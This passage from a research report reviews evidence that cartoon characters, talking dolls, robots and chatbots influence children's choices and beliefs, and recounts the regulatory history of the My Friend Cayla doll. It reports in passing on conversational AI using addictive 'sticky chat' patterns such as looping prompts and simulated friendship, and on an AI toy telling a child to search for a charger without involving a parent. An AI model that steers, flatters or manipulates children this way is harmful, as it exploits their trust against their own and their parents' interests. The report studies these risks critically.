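The swapped ads also let Kunkel look at the influence of a program without an ad for its product. Of the 17 younger children who saw the Smurfs cartoon followed by the Flintstones ad, eight chose the Smurfs' cereal and seven chose the advertised Flintstones' cereal. *The Program-Length Commercial* (Greenfield, Yut and colleagues, 1990) cites Kunkel's dissertation for the claim that a program can stimulate young children's desire for a product even more than an explicit commercial. A difference of one child cannot support that claim, and the Flintstones cartoon did not have a similar effect. Only two of the 17 younger children who saw it with the Smurfs ad chose the Flintstones' cereal.

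Greenfield and colleagues studied play rather than sales, asking 55 pairs of first and second graders to make up stories with toy figures before and after watching a Smurfs cartoon or playing a pencil game. Children who watched the cartoon and then played with Smurf toys generally copied more of it in their stories. The effect wasn't always bad, however, since the combination encouraged more advanced kinds of imagination in some of the younger children. A character can evidently shape what children do with a toy even when nobody is selling them anything.

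### Atkin's earlier test

Kunkel found only one previous experiment on host-selling, by Atkin in 1975. Atkin showed children aged three to seven an ad in which the Flintstones promoted Fruity Pebbles. One group saw it during a Flintstones program, and a second saw it during a different program after watching the Flintstones. A control group saw it during a Bugs Bunny program and watched no Flintstones cartoon.

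The children who saw the ad during the Flintstones program wanted the cereal significantly more than the control group did, but they were no more likely to confuse the ad with the program. A quarter of those who remembered the Flintstones eating cereal thought it had happened in the program. That mistake was about as common in the other groups, and slightly more common among children who had seen the Flintstones program earlier.

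Kunkel doubts that this result rules out confusion. Atkin tested what children remembered afterwards and asked no further questions of those who had forgotten the cereal scene, and more children had forgotten it in the two groups that watched the Flintstones. He also analyzed three-year-olds together with seven-year-olds, which may have hidden an effect on the youngest. These objections are reasonable, but they do not undermine Atkin's finding about desire. That finding also gives some reason to think that host-selling persuades children under seven, because his sample was mostly younger than Kunkel's older group.

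### Characters on packages, in films and in games

Most later experiments dropped the program and put the character on a package. *The impact on dietary outcomes of licensed and brand equity characters* (Packer, Russell and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 20 experiments on unhealthy food and combined the results of five that asked children to rate the taste. A character on the package raised the ratings by 0.27 of a standard deviation, which is a small effect. With an effect of that size, the average child who gets the character's package rates the food higher than about 61% of the children who get the plain one.

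Effects on choice can look much larger. In *Influence of Licensed Characters on Children's Taste and Snack Preferences* (2010), Roberto, Baik and colleagues offered pairs of matching snacks to 40 children aged about four to six. One package in each pair carried a picture of Scooby-Doo, Dora the Explorer or Shrek. Depending on the snack, between 72.5% and 87.5% of the children chose the one with the character, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *Cartoon characters attract kids to junk food, study finds* (2010). A choice between two otherwise identical snacks probably exaggerates a character's influence, because price, taste and parents also affect the choice in a store.

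Some of a cartoon character's influence comes from children's familiarity with it. In an experiment that Packer and colleagues reviewed, Smits and Vandebosch showed 57 Belgian six- and seven-year-olds chocolate and cookies next to either Kabouter Plop, a gnome from children's television, or an unknown garden gnome. Both gnomes increased how often the children said they would ask for the food, but Plop had a larger effect. Kotler and colleagues got a similar result with *Sesame Street* characters and 343 American children aged two to six.

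A character can make food seem tastier to children even when it has no natural link to the product. When McGale and colleagues put one snack brand's mascot on another brand's package, British children rated the food as tastier than the same food with no mascot, but they were not more likely to pick it as their final snack.

Naderer and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the case of an AI character that mentions a product in the middle of a story. They showed 363 Austrian children aged 6 to 15 a seven-minute clip from a Smurfs film. Children were more likely to choose M&Ms afterwards if the candy appeared in the background, and more likely still if a character interacted with it. Age made no difference. No break or bumper separated the candy from the story, and the clip influenced children's choices without a sales pitch.

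Other experiments found no effect:

- Putnam and colleagues had 132 children aged four and five play a game with Dora the Explorer. Whether the game featured chips and soda or a banana and orange juice made no significant difference to which snack and drink they chose.
- Jain and colleagues showed Indian teenagers a chocolate ad with Mickey Mouse, which made them no more likely to say they would buy the chocolate.
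- Leonard and colleagues found in three tests that licensed characters made children more likely to choose a snack. In a fourth, Scooby-Doo had no significant effect on how much children liked some cookies or how many they ate.

Ogle and colleagues even found the reverse among 149 children aged six to nine, who more often chose the less healthy foods when the package had no character on it.

The influence of characters may fade with age, but the evidence is inconsistent. *The Power of Packaging*, a review of food packages aimed at children, covered 13 studies of cartoon characters. Nine found that characters increased children's liking or desire for the food, and five of those nine had tested younger children. But in Packer and colleagues' review, ten of the 15 studies that examined age found that it made no significant difference.

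Characters can still appeal to older children. In *The impact of characters like Tony the Tiger and other child-targeted techniques*, Mulligan, Remedios and colleagues (2023) showed food ads to 1,341 Canadians aged 9 to 12. The children rated on a five-point scale how much they wanted the food, whether they would buy it and whether they would ask an adult for it. Ratings averaged 3.19 for ads without characters, 3.80 for ads with licensed characters (borrowed from films or television) and 3.98 for ads with the food brands' own mascots. The effect was similar at ages 9 to 10 and 11 to 12.

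The Canadian broadcast code exempts characters that an advertiser created, but these results give no evidence that such characters are less persuasive than licensed ones. Packer and colleagues also estimated similar effects on taste for the two kinds, although only the estimate for brands' own characters was statistically clear. Mulligan and colleagues' results do not prove that mascots are more persuasive than licensed characters, however. The researchers could not always find mascots from brands that Canadian children didn't know, so some children may have been responding to a familiar cereal.

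### When the character recommends carrots

Characters can also draw children to food that parents approve of. In the study by Roberto and colleagues, children were much more likely to choose carrots with a character on the package. But the character did not significantly improve how the carrots tasted to them, as it did for graham crackers and gummy fruit snacks. The study included only 40 children, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the carrots' taste. FoodNavigator-USA reports that the researchers concluded that regulators should restrict characters on unhealthy food, and did not recommend using more of them to promote healthy food.

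Lapierre and colleagues gave 80 children aged four to six a cereal called either Healthy Bits or Sugar Bits, with or without penguins from the film *Happy Feet* on the box. Food in Canada reports that children who got Sugar Bits without the penguins liked the taste less than the other three groups did. The penguins made no difference to how much children liked Healthy Bits. The researchers worried that a character could override a child's judgment about which food was healthier. That seems a fair reading, because the name "Sugar Bits" put children off only when the box had no penguins.

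Other work on vegetables is more encouraging. *Development and Proof-of-Concept Evaluation of a Sensory Science-Based Model for Product Development* describes a 2015 review, which found that cartoon characters made children more willing to try a vegetable. *Improving Willingness to Try Fruits and Vegetables Among Low-Income Children* reports that, at one site, a character called Freggie seemed to make children more willing to taste five of six recipes. The same article describes research by de Droog and colleagues, who found that a picture book about carrots led children to eat more of them. Children ate the most when the adult read the book interactively and had them imitate the characters. This hints that taking part adds to a character's influence, though the reader was a person and the character could not respond.

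### Confusion or trust

Host-selling might harm children in two main ways. They may mistake the ad for part of the program and so not judge it as an ad. They may also trust or love the character, which makes them want the product even if they know they are watching an ad. A clear label could correct the mistake but would not change how they feel about the character.

Labels can reduce confusion if they are explicit enough. Kunkel describes an experiment in which Ballard-Campbell replaced the networks' usual bumper with a red stop sign and a voice telling children to get ready for a commercial. Correct identification of ads rose from 55% to 76% among four-year-olds and from 71% to 91% among eight-year-olds. The networks' bumpers had made almost no difference. The bumpers in Kunkel's experiment showed the program's characters, which is unlikely to have helped children notice that the program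 had stopped.

In Kunkel's study, host-selling confused the younger children without making them want the cereal more. The confusion explanation could still hold, because confusion may matter only for children who would otherwise be skeptical of the ad. Kunkel had predicted that host-selling would stop the older children from applying what they knew about ads and so make them react more like the younger ones, and their ratings roughly fit that prediction.

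Before the children in Kunkel's experiment rated the cereal, an interviewer asked them whether they had seen part of the show or a commercial. In the host-selling condition, 35 of the 41 older children answered correctly, yet the group still rated the cereal more highly. They may have formed their opinion while watching, before anyone prompted them to think about commercials. Even so, recognizing the ad a few minutes later did not undo its effect. Kunkel did not report whether the children who wanted the cereal most were the ones who had failed to recognize the ad.

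Two other studies that Kunkel describes suggest that understanding advertising does little to protect children from its influence. Ross and colleagues showed boys aged 8 to 14 an ad for a model race car, with or without a famous driver. The boys aged 11 to 14 understood the ad's purpose better than the younger boys and were more skeptical of its claims, but the driver made both age groups want the toy more. Rossiter and Robertson asked boys in first, third and fifth grade what they wanted for Christmas. In early November, boys who understood and distrusted advertising asked for fewer of the toys advertised on television than the other boys did. By late December, after weeks of toy commercials, they asked for as many as the others.

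The package experiments strengthen the case that characters influence children through something besides confusion, because a child is unlikely to mistake a cracker box for a program. But "trust" may be too specific a word for this influence. *What Is Influencer Marketing and How Does It Target Children?* explains that advertising researchers divide a speaker's credibility into trustworthiness and expertise, and a child can want Shrek's crackers without believing that Shrek is an honest judge of them. Packer and colleagues suggest both that characters gain children's trust and that children's good feelings about a character transfer to the product. The experiments mostly measured what children liked and chose, so they cannot separate these two explanations.

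Confusion probably contributes to the effect of host-selling, but affection for the character seems able to change a child's choices even when the child isn't confused. If so, having an AI character say "this is an ad" before recommending a toy would fix only part of the problem.

### The 2004 task force

The American Psychological Association's task force on advertising, whose members included Wilcox and Kunkel, concluded that advertising to children under seven or eight is "inherently unfair" because young children do not recognize persuasive intent. Its main recommendation was that the government restrict such advertising. The Federal Trade Commission had considered banning television advertising to young children in the late 1970s, but Congress made it drop the plan by threatening its funding.

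The argument is strong for young children, but it gives little guidance on what to do once a child understands ads. In Kunkel's study, desire for the cereal rose among the seven- and eight-year-olds, who were just beginning to understand them. The task force did not claim that children are safe at eight, and it left open the age at which they stop being especially vulnerable. It said that a mature understanding also requires knowing that ads are biased and learning to allow for the bias, and that researchers had done much less to establish when children can do that.

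Almost all the research available to the task force concerned television. The task force said psychologists knew "virtually nothing" about how children recognize sales messages in interactive advertising or defend themselves against them.

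## Experiments with characters that talk back to children

Since the American Psychological Association's task force reported in 2004, several teams have built characters that answer children, mostly to teach them. These characters steer children constantly, and with some success, by choosing the subject, asking the questions and helping a child who gets stuck. Other researchers have used dolls and robots to test whether children will follow bad advice from a machine.

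### Learning arithmetic from Dora

Sandra Calvert, a psychologist at Georgetown University, led the best-known work on what she calls intelligent characters. *Young Children's Mathematical Learning From Intelligent Characters* (2020), by Calvert, Putnam and colleagues, describes three studies in which 217 children, nearly all aged four to six, played a math game with the TV cartoon character Dora the Explorer. The game taught the "add-1 rule", that adding one to a number gives the next number.

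Dora asks the child to help her collect supplies for her cousin's birthday party. Three balloons come down a conveyor belt, then one more, and Dora asks, "What does 3 and 1 make?" If the child doesn't work it out in time, a fox grabs the balloons and Dora encourages the child to try again. The belt slows down, then Dora counts the balloons aloud with the child, and finally her monkey friend gives the answer.

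A researcher hidden behind a screen, not the software, listened to each child and picked Dora's replies from a fixed menu. The studies therefore show what a character could teach if it understood young children well and never left its script. Today's language models come much closer to understanding children, but their replies are not limited to a fixed menu.

Before the game, the researchers measured each child's bond with Dora by asking whether she was trustworthy, cute, a friend, and someone who made the child feel safe. Children answered on a five-point scale of smiley faces, and the average score was about 3.5 in all three studies.

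The first study had 50 children and no comparison group. After excluding 12 who already knew the rule, the researchers found that children with stronger bonds reached the right answers faster. Each extra point on the bond scale was associated with solving a problem almost six seconds faster, after adjusting for age and how much the child talked to Dora. Children who answered more of her math questions were also faster. Chatting with her about things like their favorite balloon color made no difference.

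In the second study, the researchers randomly assigned 94 children to play either with Dora or with an unseen woman's voice that gave the same kind of help. Both groups solved the problems in the game equally fast. Afterwards, an experimenter gave them four similar problems using real stickers and crayons. Among children who had still been learning the rule, those who had played with Dora solved about half a problem more on average.

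The third study tested whether Dora's responses to children made a difference. All 73 children played with her, but for about half of them she carried on regardless of what they said, as she would on television. The children with the responsive Dora later solved, on average, about 0.7 more of the four problems with real objects. Calvert and colleagues attribute much of this difference to those children answering more of her math questions. But the responsive version also gave children extra attempts and hints and lasted about two minutes longer, so the result combines the benefits of conversation and practice.

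### How much the bond contributed

Random assignment makes it fairly clear that a responsive Dora taught better than an unresponsive one. The evidence about the bond is weaker, because the researchers measured how children felt about Dora but did not change it. Children who were fond of her may also have been more confident with adults or more used to this kind of game.

The second study makes this a real possibility. Children who were fonder of Dora tended to answer faster there too, although the link just missed statistical significance. But that analysis included 34 children who had played with only the woman's voice and did not meet Dora in the game. If fondness for Dora went with speed even among them, it probably reflected something else about those children. Calvert and colleagues did not report the result for that group separately.

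The same article describes two earlier experiments with toddlers that come closer to testing the bond itself. Toddlers played for three months with a character they had never seen before, either a plush puppet or an interactive toy personalized for them. They then watched the character on a screen as it put objects in order of size. They learned the skill better than toddlers who had not met the character, and those who had nurtured the toy most during play learned the most. A company could apparently turn an unknown character into an effective teacher within three months, without a television series.

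The children in the Dora studies were not especially devoted to her. No parent in the first study named her as their child's favorite character, and only 3.8% and 6.8% did in the other two. Calvert told Education Week (2019) that Dora could be replaced with whichever character a child loves. A child's favorite character might teach even better, but the studies did not test this.

The article also proposes ways to keep a child's attention. Eye tracking could show where children are looking, and motion sensors whether they are sitting squarely in their seats. If a child looked or moved away for long enough, the character would speak or make a sound to draw the child back. Good teachers do much the same, but in a product that earns more from longer use, this would be engagement steering, even if the code were identical to a teaching product's. Dora's game, at least, ended after 12 or 16 problems.

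### Elinor's questions

Ying Xu and Mark Warschauer used working AI in place of a hidden researcher. Their project, Converse to Learn, adapted Elinor, a character from a PBS children's program, so that she asks viewers about the science in an episode and responds to what they say. According to the Digital Wellness Lab, children answered 92.8% of her questions in an early trial, and 87.8% of those answers were on topic, so about four in five questions received a relevant answer.

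In a later experiment, children who talked with Elinor did better on a science test than children who watched an episode without any interaction. Xu and colleagues also compared the conversational Elinor with a version that only pretended to interact. She asked a question, paused, and carried on as if the child had answered, as characters in many children's programs do. The conversational version had only a marginally significant advantage. Much of the benefit may therefore come from asking a good question at the right moment, which television could already do.

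These experiments are the best argument against requiring AI characters to speak only when spoken to. Elinor and Dora proactively steer children by asking questions, and the lessons depend on those questions. But there is little evidence that the benefits last. The Digital Wellness Lab points out that Calvert's team tested children immediately after the game, so nobody knows how long they remembered the rule.

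A high response rate is also useful for purposes other than teaching. The children in the first Dora study answered about 80% of Dora's small talk, which included a question about their age. In an experiment by Bethel and colleagues, children were as willing to tell a secret to a robot as to an adult, and needed about as much prompting. A child will probably reveal a good deal to a character that asks about her friends, and a company whose character has persistent memory could use the answers later.

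Questions can also prolong a conversation for no good reason. A conference poster, *The Anatomy of "Sticky Chats"* (2026), identified five patterns it calls addictive in transcripts from 30 families with children aged five to eight: looping prompts, simulated friendships, false promises, pseudo-praise and convincing hallucinations (plausible statements the AI made up). The study was not an experiment, so it cannot establish how much longer each pattern keeps a child talking. It does suggest that a rule would need to distinguish Elinor's questions from looping prompts, which can't be done by looking at a question's grammar.

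### A doll that approved of hitting

*My Doll Says It's OK* (Williams, Breazeal and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a talking doll could change children's judgments. The researchers asked 40 children aged 4 to 10 whether five things were "OK or not OK". Two were moral questions, about teasing and hitting another child. The other three were about social conventions: taking out a toy at snack time, standing up during story time and wearing a costume to daycare.

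Some children then played tic-tac-toe with My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll with a toddler's voice, which a researcher operated remotely. Others played with a friendly adult, and a control group had no partner. All the children answered the questions again. This time, the doll or the adult first said each thing was OK, but did not argue if the child disagreed.

Children with either partner changed more answers from "not OK" to "OK" than the control group did. The adult had a stronger effect than the doll, mainly on the questions about conventions. The doll's effect was statistically significant for the moral questions but not the convention questions. This surprised the researchers because children usually hold more firmly to moral rules.

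That surprising result needs a larger study before anyone relies on it. Only 12 children heard the doll's opinions, and only two of the questions were moral. Chance alone would produce an effect as large as the doll's on those questions about 3% of the time, which is weak evidence when the researchers made six such comparisons. Some children may also have been experimenting with the doll. After Cayla approved of teasing, one boy stared at her and chose "not OK", then agreed with her on the next three questions.

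The second test was more reassuring. An experimenter gave each of 31 children a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look, and left them with the doll, with an adult, or alone for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the doll or the adult encouraged the child to open the box, starting with a hint about a surprise and ending with a direct instruction. Six of the 12 children with the adult opened it. One boy with the doll moved the box out of reach and told Cayla she was being very naughty. The eight children with the doll waited an average of 4 minutes 58 seconds, about as long as the children left alone.

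But opening the box meant disobeying an instruction an adult had just given. Most of what a company might want a character to suggest, such as asking for a toy or playing for another ten minutes, would not require disobeying anyone. *What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes an AI toy that ran low on power and told a five-year-old to find a charger. He began searching the house, and the toy did not suggest asking a parent. This is one anecdote, but the child did what the toy asked when no adult had told him not to.

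The children in the experiment also got to know Cayla only through a game of tic-tac-toe. Williams and colleagues expected a doll would have more influence if the child spent more time with it or if it sounded like an adult.

### Robots that gave wrong answers

Williams and colleagues asked about right and wrong, where a child might think that opinions can differ. In *Children conform, adults resist*, Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018) used a question of fact. They adapted a 1950s experiment in which people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give obviously wrong answers, but had a group of small robots give those answers instead.

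Adults resisted the robots, but children aged seven to nine did not. The children scored 87% on the test when alone and 75% with the robots present. Of their wrong answers, 74% matched the robots', according to DoveMed's *Robots Have Power To Significantly Influence Children's Opinions*. Vollmer suggested to Bower of Science News that children may see a robot as a social character, while adults see a machine.

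These children had no attachment to the robots, so a machine can evidently influence a child without a bond. But the result may depend on the children facing a group of robots. A plush toy in a bedroom is usually alone, and the experiment does not show whether a single robot would have had the same effect.

A child may still trust a character after catching it making mistakes. One boy in the Cayla study, whom the researchers call Avery, disagreed with the doll every time and often scolded her. Afterwards he said that she always told the truth, because "She is a very nice doll." Across the study, children's ratings of Cayla's truthfulness did not predict whether they went along with her. Surveys that ask children whether they trust a toy may therefore be a poor guide to what they will do when it makes a suggestion.

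Familiarity can also affect whom children believe. In an experiment by Corriveau and Harris, cited by Calvert and colleagues, two teachers gave different names for a new object, and children aged three to five were more likely to believe the teacher they knew. Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that researchers have begun comparing young children's trust in AI with their trust in people, but that when and why children trust AI are still open questions.

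### Warm and plain chatbots

The style of a chatbot's replies can affect how close older children feel to it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed two short conversations to 284 American children aged 11 to 15 and one parent of each. In both, a student complains that classmates ignored her ideas for a group project, and the chatbot encourages her to talk to them.

The relational chatbot talks like a friend and tells the student, "I care, and I'm always here to listen to you, anytime." The transparent chatbot is polite and supportive, but mentions that AI has no feelings and talks about what students in general experience. The children rated each one from 1 to 5.

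| Children's rating | Relational chatbot | Transparent chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Likable | 4.39 | 3.78 |
| Human-like | 4.03 | 3.30 |
| Trustworthy | 3.95 | 3.64 |
| Emotionally close | 3.62 | 2.83 |
| Helpful | 4.29 | 3.88 |

Sixty-seven percent of the children preferred the relational chatbot, 14% preferred the transparent one and 19% liked both equally. Parents were more cautious when choosing for their child, but 53% still preferred the relational chatbot, compared with 29% who preferred the transparent one. These percentages exclude people who were unsure or wanted neither, including 31 of the children.

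Kim and colleagues go too far in concluding that a chatbot can be open about being a machine without seeming less helpful. They base this on the difference in helpfulness not being statistically significant, but the relational chatbot scored 0.41 points higher, a larger gap than the 0.31 points for trust that they treat as real. The two analyses adjusted for different things, which may be why only the trust difference was significant. Children may well have found the transparent chatbot somewhat less helpful. The clearest result is for emotional closeness, where the gap was largest and held up in further checks.

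The children who preferred the relational chatbot had, on average, worse family relationships (by about 0.5 of a standard deviation), more anxiety (by about 0.6) and more stress than those who preferred the transparent one. They also had weaker friendships than children who liked both chatbots equally. Parents' reports of depression showed no clear difference.

Two-thirds of the children preferred the relational chatbot, and their average anxiety was close to the norm for their age. The 35 or so who preferred the transparent chatbot were less anxious than average. Kim and colleagues take this difference to mean that relational chatbots appeal especially to vulnerable children, but a preference for a warm chatbot is a poor way to identify a child in trouble. If designers made chatbots plainer only for "at-risk" children, most of the children who prefer the warm version would still have it.

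The children read the conversations rather than taking part in them, and the study does not show that a warm style makes a child dependent over months. Both chatbots gave the same good advice, and the researchers did not ask whether children would be more likely to follow it if it came from the warmer one.

### How researchers measure a bond

Most of these findings depend on questionnaires developed for television characters. The four questions about Dora come from a longer questionnaire on children's favorite characters. Calvert's team kept the part about attachment and friendship because it was the only one young children answered consistently enough.

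One of the questions is whether the child believes what Dora says, which is a drawback for studying persuasion. A child who believes her gets a higher bond score by definition. If children with high scores then followed Dora's suggestions more often, it would be hard to tell whether they did so out of affection or because they already believed her.

Researchers can ask parents instead, but parents may not know. In the three Dora studies, parents' ratings of how much their child liked her correlated at only 0.23 to 0.32 with the children's own answers, where 1 is perfect agreement. Yet Hoffman, Owen and Calvert (2021) relied on parents' reports on 92 children when they concluded, in *Parent Reports of Young Children's Parasocial Relationships with Conversational Agents*, that young children form close emotional ties with voice assistants such as Alexa.

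Blake, Carter and Velloso (2025), in *Are Measures of Children's Parasocial Relationships Ready for Conversational AI?*, argue that the existing scales poorly suit characters that respond. OwnYourAI, a technology consultancy, summarizes their main objections in its *Enterprise AI Analysis*. The researchers reviewed 24 studies from 1976 to 2024, about half of which relied on parents' reports. The studies covered children from six months to 16 years old, often without adapting the questions to their age. The scales mostly ask about a favorite character and a positive friendship, so they can miss a child's relationship with a villain, a mentor or a romantic partner. They also tend to treat "real" and "pretend" as the only options, although a child can know that a chatbot is a machine and still pretend it is a friend.

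In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), the same researchers, Blake, Carter and Velloso, analyzed discussions among 4,172 users of Character.AI's official online community. About half were aged 13 to 17. They used characters to calm themselves down, write stories and try out identities, and they made tricksters and "dark souls" as well as comforting characters. These users were unusually keen, so they are a poor guide to how common each use is. A questionnaire about safe, cute friends would clearly miss much of what they were doing.

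Character.AI also hosted characters from preschool programs, including Dora. A child might well give this Dora the same trust score as Calvert's, even though Calvert's could say only what a researcher had prepared and Character.AI's could say whatever the language model produced.

Blake and colleagues want researchers to study behavior too, such as whether a child turns to the character for comfort. Banks similarly objects that scales built for one-sided relationships leave out how people set limits with a machine or regain trust in it after it lets them down. For persuasion, knowing whether a child can say no to the character, and what the character does next, would be especially useful. The children who scolded Cayla did so unprompted, and none of the four questions about Dora would have detected this.

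### Testing the bond and persuasion together

None of these experiments randomly gave some children a stronger bond with an AI character and then measured how well the character persuaded them. Each one covers only part of the question:

- In the toddler experiments, children got to know a character over three months, but the researchers measured learning.
- *Exploring the Effects of a Social Robot's Speech Entrainment and Backstory* describes an experiment that varied whether a robot matched a child's way of speaking and whether it had a backstory. The researchers expected both to affect rapport, but they looked at how well children learned new words in a single session.
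- Kim and colleagues varied a chatbot's warmth and measured trust and closeness, but neither chatbot was selling anything.
- Williams and Vollmer measured whether children went along with a machine, but did not vary how attached the children were to it.

Kunkel's experiment on host-selling did measure whether children wanted a product after spending time with a character, but his cartoon characters could not answer.

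The claim that a stronger bond makes an AI character more persuasive is a reasonable inference from several kinds of study. Familiar characters teach better, warm chatbots seem more trustworthy, and cartoon characters on packages affect what children choose. But the effect could be anywhere from trivial to large, and it might differ between a request to buy something and a request to stay. Children who know a character well might even find it easier to argue with.

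A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could give every child the same talking toy for a month, turn on persistent memory in half of the toys, and check whether the children with those toys became more attached to them. The toy could then recommend one of two equally good sets of stickers, and the child would choose which to keep. In a second test, the toy could ask for one more story after the child had said goodnight. The choices would need to be harmless, and researchers would have to explain the trick afterwards, as Williams and colleagues did when they showed the children how they had operated Cayla.

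Shah and Murphy-Reuter report that the Digital Wellness Lab reviewed more than 30 policy briefs, white papers and reports on children and AI from 2020 to 2025, and that only about 5% examined how AI affects children's attachments and relationships.

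## My Friend Cayla, the doll that praised Disney films

My Friend Cayla, the doll that Williams and colleagues operated by remote control in their experiments, was also a popular toy. The version sold in stores used a phone app with ready-made answers, some of which praised Disney's films and theme parks. In December 2016, consumer groups in Europe and the United States complained to regulators about the doll's privacy, security and hidden advertising. Germany banned the doll because of its microphone, but no authority appears to have ruled on the endorsements.

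### How Cayla answered a question

Genesis Toys, based in Los Angeles, launched Cayla in 2014 and brought the doll to American stores in August 2015, according to Kidscreen's *My Friend Cayla wants to own the talking-toy conversation* (2015). The box recommended the doll for children aged four and up, and the marketing promised "a real friend". Dolls had talked for decades. Mattel's Chatty Cathy, released in 1959, could say 11 phrases (Vlahos, 2015) but could not respond to what a child said.

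Cayla's body contained little more than a Bluetooth headset with a microphone and a speaker. An app on the parent's phone or tablet did the computing. When a child asked a question, the doll sent the sound to the app, which turned it into text using speech recognition from Nuance Communications and looked for the question in a stored database. If the app found a match, Cayla spoke the prepared answer. If not, the app searched Wikipedia, or a weather site for weather questions, and Cayla read out the result.

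This often went wrong. When a parent who reviews toys at The Rock Father asked Cayla what her favorite movie was, she answered "Yep."

The app also had a list of forbidden words. Munro (2015), in *Making children's toys swear*, counted about 1,500 in the British version. If a child used one, or if one turned up in a Wikipedia article, Cayla said she didn't want to talk about it.

### What she said about Disney and Toys R Us

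Munro, who works for a security firm, was looking for ways to hack the doll when he noticed what he called obvious product placement in the database. If a child asked Cayla whether she had been to Toys R Us, which sold the doll, she replied, "I've been to Toys R Us. Hasn't everyone?" She then giggled and said she loved looking at the new toys and wished she could work there.

The Norwegian Consumer Council, a publicly funded consumer organization, examined the answers more thoroughly in 2016, when it hired a consultancy to test Cayla, a robot called i-Que from the same company, and Mattel's Hello Barbie. The consultants extracted the stored answers from the Cayla and i-Que apps, and *#Toyfail* (Norwegian Consumer Council, 2016) reports many references to Disney movies and Nickelodeon cartoons. *Privacy Groups Claim These Popular Dolls Spy on Kids* (Roberts, 2016) gives examples from the American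 complaint: Cayla's favorite movie was *The Little Mermaid*, her favorite song was "Let It Go" from *Frozen*, and she loved going to Disneyland and wanted to visit Epcot.

Accounts differ on whether Cayla brought up Disney unprompted. CIO, a technology news site, reported that the groups said the toys repeatedly put Disney endorsements into conversations. But the Norwegian Consumer Council's *Complaint regarding user agreements and privacy policies for internet-connected toys* (2016) describes the endorsements as stored answers to certain questions, which fits how the app worked. In *FTC Complaint Focuses on Data Privacy of Internet-Connected Toys* (2016), a mother told Davis that her daughter had asked Cayla about Disney after a family trip there, and that the answer hadn't felt like product placement.

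So most of this was probably not proactive steering, because the child had to ask first. But unlike a question about Toys R Us, which already names the store, a question about Cayla's favorite movie let whoever wrote the script choose which movie to name.

### Whether anyone paid for the praise

The evidence of a commercial motive is suggestive but incomplete. ToyQuest, the company behind the app, had licensing agreements with Disney and Nickelodeon. Disney told ABC News that it had no agreement with Genesis and had not known about the lines, according to WEIS Radio's *Consumer Advocacy Groups Say Interactive Toys 'Cayla' and 'i-Que' Lack Protections*. That denial didn't cover ToyQuest, whose terms of use gave the same Hong Kong address as Genesis. But a toy company normally pays Disney to use its characters, so the licenses gave ToyQuest a reason to want Disney to stay popular but don't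 show that Disney paid for the praise.

Some of Cayla's other answers make a paid campaign look less likely. Disney had owned *Star Wars* since 2012, yet when the reviewer's children asked about it, Cayla said, "I am not interested in space movies with lots of fighting," though she said she liked Princess Leia. She also complained about the fighting in *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*, which belonged to Nickelodeon. A scriptwriter may have been inventing the tastes of a stereotypical little girl. That would not rule out a deal covering particular films, and only the contracts could show whether there was one.

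Hello Barbie is a clearer case of selling than Cayla. She chatted about her friends and pets, which Mattel sold separately. ToyTalk, which supplied her speech software, promised not to use children's data to advertise to them. These remarks didn't break that promise because they required no data, and they didn't require an outside sponsor either.

Cayla's British list of forbidden words included "gay marriage". The Norwegian list included the words for "homosexual", "lesbian", "atheism" and "religion", but not those for "heterosexual" or "Christianity". Parents might reasonably want a doll to leave such subjects to them, but the Norwegian list blocked some and allowed others. This was a mild form of moral steering, and parents could not see it unless somebody opened the database.

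### The complaints of December 2016

Four American groups filed a joint complaint with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces general consumer law. Most of the complaint concerned privacy. The groups said Genesis and Nuance collected recordings of children's voices without the notice and parental consent that US law requires for children under 13. The app asked for the sum of 11 and 16 to check that an adult was agreeing to the terms.

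The security complaint was the easiest to demonstrate. A new phone could connect to Cayla without a code or button press. Bouvet's *Investigation of privacy and security issues with smart toys* (2016) describes first-time connections from up to 13 meters away in open space. At shorter range, a stranger outside a child's window could have listened and talked through the doll.

The advertising complaint was that Genesis had programmed dozens of endorsements into the doll without telling anyone. In the Center for Digital Democracy's *Internet-Connected Toys Are Spying on Kids, Threatening Their Privacy and Security* (2016), the groups argued that young children would have difficulty recognizing these endorsements as advertising. The research on persuasive intent supports this argument.

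The Norwegian Consumer Council also objected to terms that allowed Genesis to show targeted ads based on personal information. This objection was to a right the company had reserved, and the Council's tests found no sign that Genesis received any data about the children. The stored endorsements were in use, but they were not tailored to the listener.

The Council sent its complaint to Norway's data protection authority and consumer ombudsman, and asked whether the endorsements broke the country's rules on marketing to children. Consumer groups elsewhere in Europe complained to their own authorities, and their umbrella organization, BEUC, wrote to the European Commission, as it announced in *Consumer organisations across the EU take action against flawed internet-connected toys* (2016).

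### What the authorities did

Germany acted first, when its telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur (2017), announced on February 17, 2017 that it had banned Cayla as a concealed surveillance device. German law prohibits transmitters that are disguised as everyday objects and are particularly suitable for secretly recording speech or images. The agency warned that a company could use such a toy to advertise to the child or the parents, but advertising was not part of the legal test, so the law would have allowed a doll with the same Disney lines and no microphone.

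The French case also concerned security and data. In November 2017 France's data protection authority ordered Genesis to comply with French privacy law within two months, according to the law firm CMS. It later closed the case. IAPP's *CNIL closes formal notice against IoT toy company* reports that Genesis had fixed several of the problems and that the authority concluded the toys no longer processed data covered by the law.

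In the United States, the advertising industry's watchdog for children, the Children's Advertising Review Unit (CARU), opened an inquiry. The questions to Genesis listed in CARU (2017) covered consent, voice recordings, security and whether the packaging misled parents about privacy, but not the endorsements, even though children's advertising is the unit's main work. Genesis gave no substantive reply, and in July 2017 the unit referred the company to the FTC.

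EPIC (2017), one of the groups that filed the original complaint, reported that the FTC had promised in January to review it carefully. By December the FTC had announced no action, and the groups protested in *Consumer and Privacy Groups Demand Action on Toys That Spy on Children* (Consumer Federation of America, 2017). Target and Toys R Us had stopped selling the toys by then, but Amazon had not.

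The endorsements may have received so little attention because the other claims were easier to prove. Anyone with a phone could show that Cayla accepted connections from strangers. Proving hidden advertising required finding out who had agreed to what, and there was less reason to investigate once stores began removing the doll.

### What American consumer law offers

The FCC's host-selling rule covers only children's programs, so the main US law that applied to Cayla's endorsements was the FTC's general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

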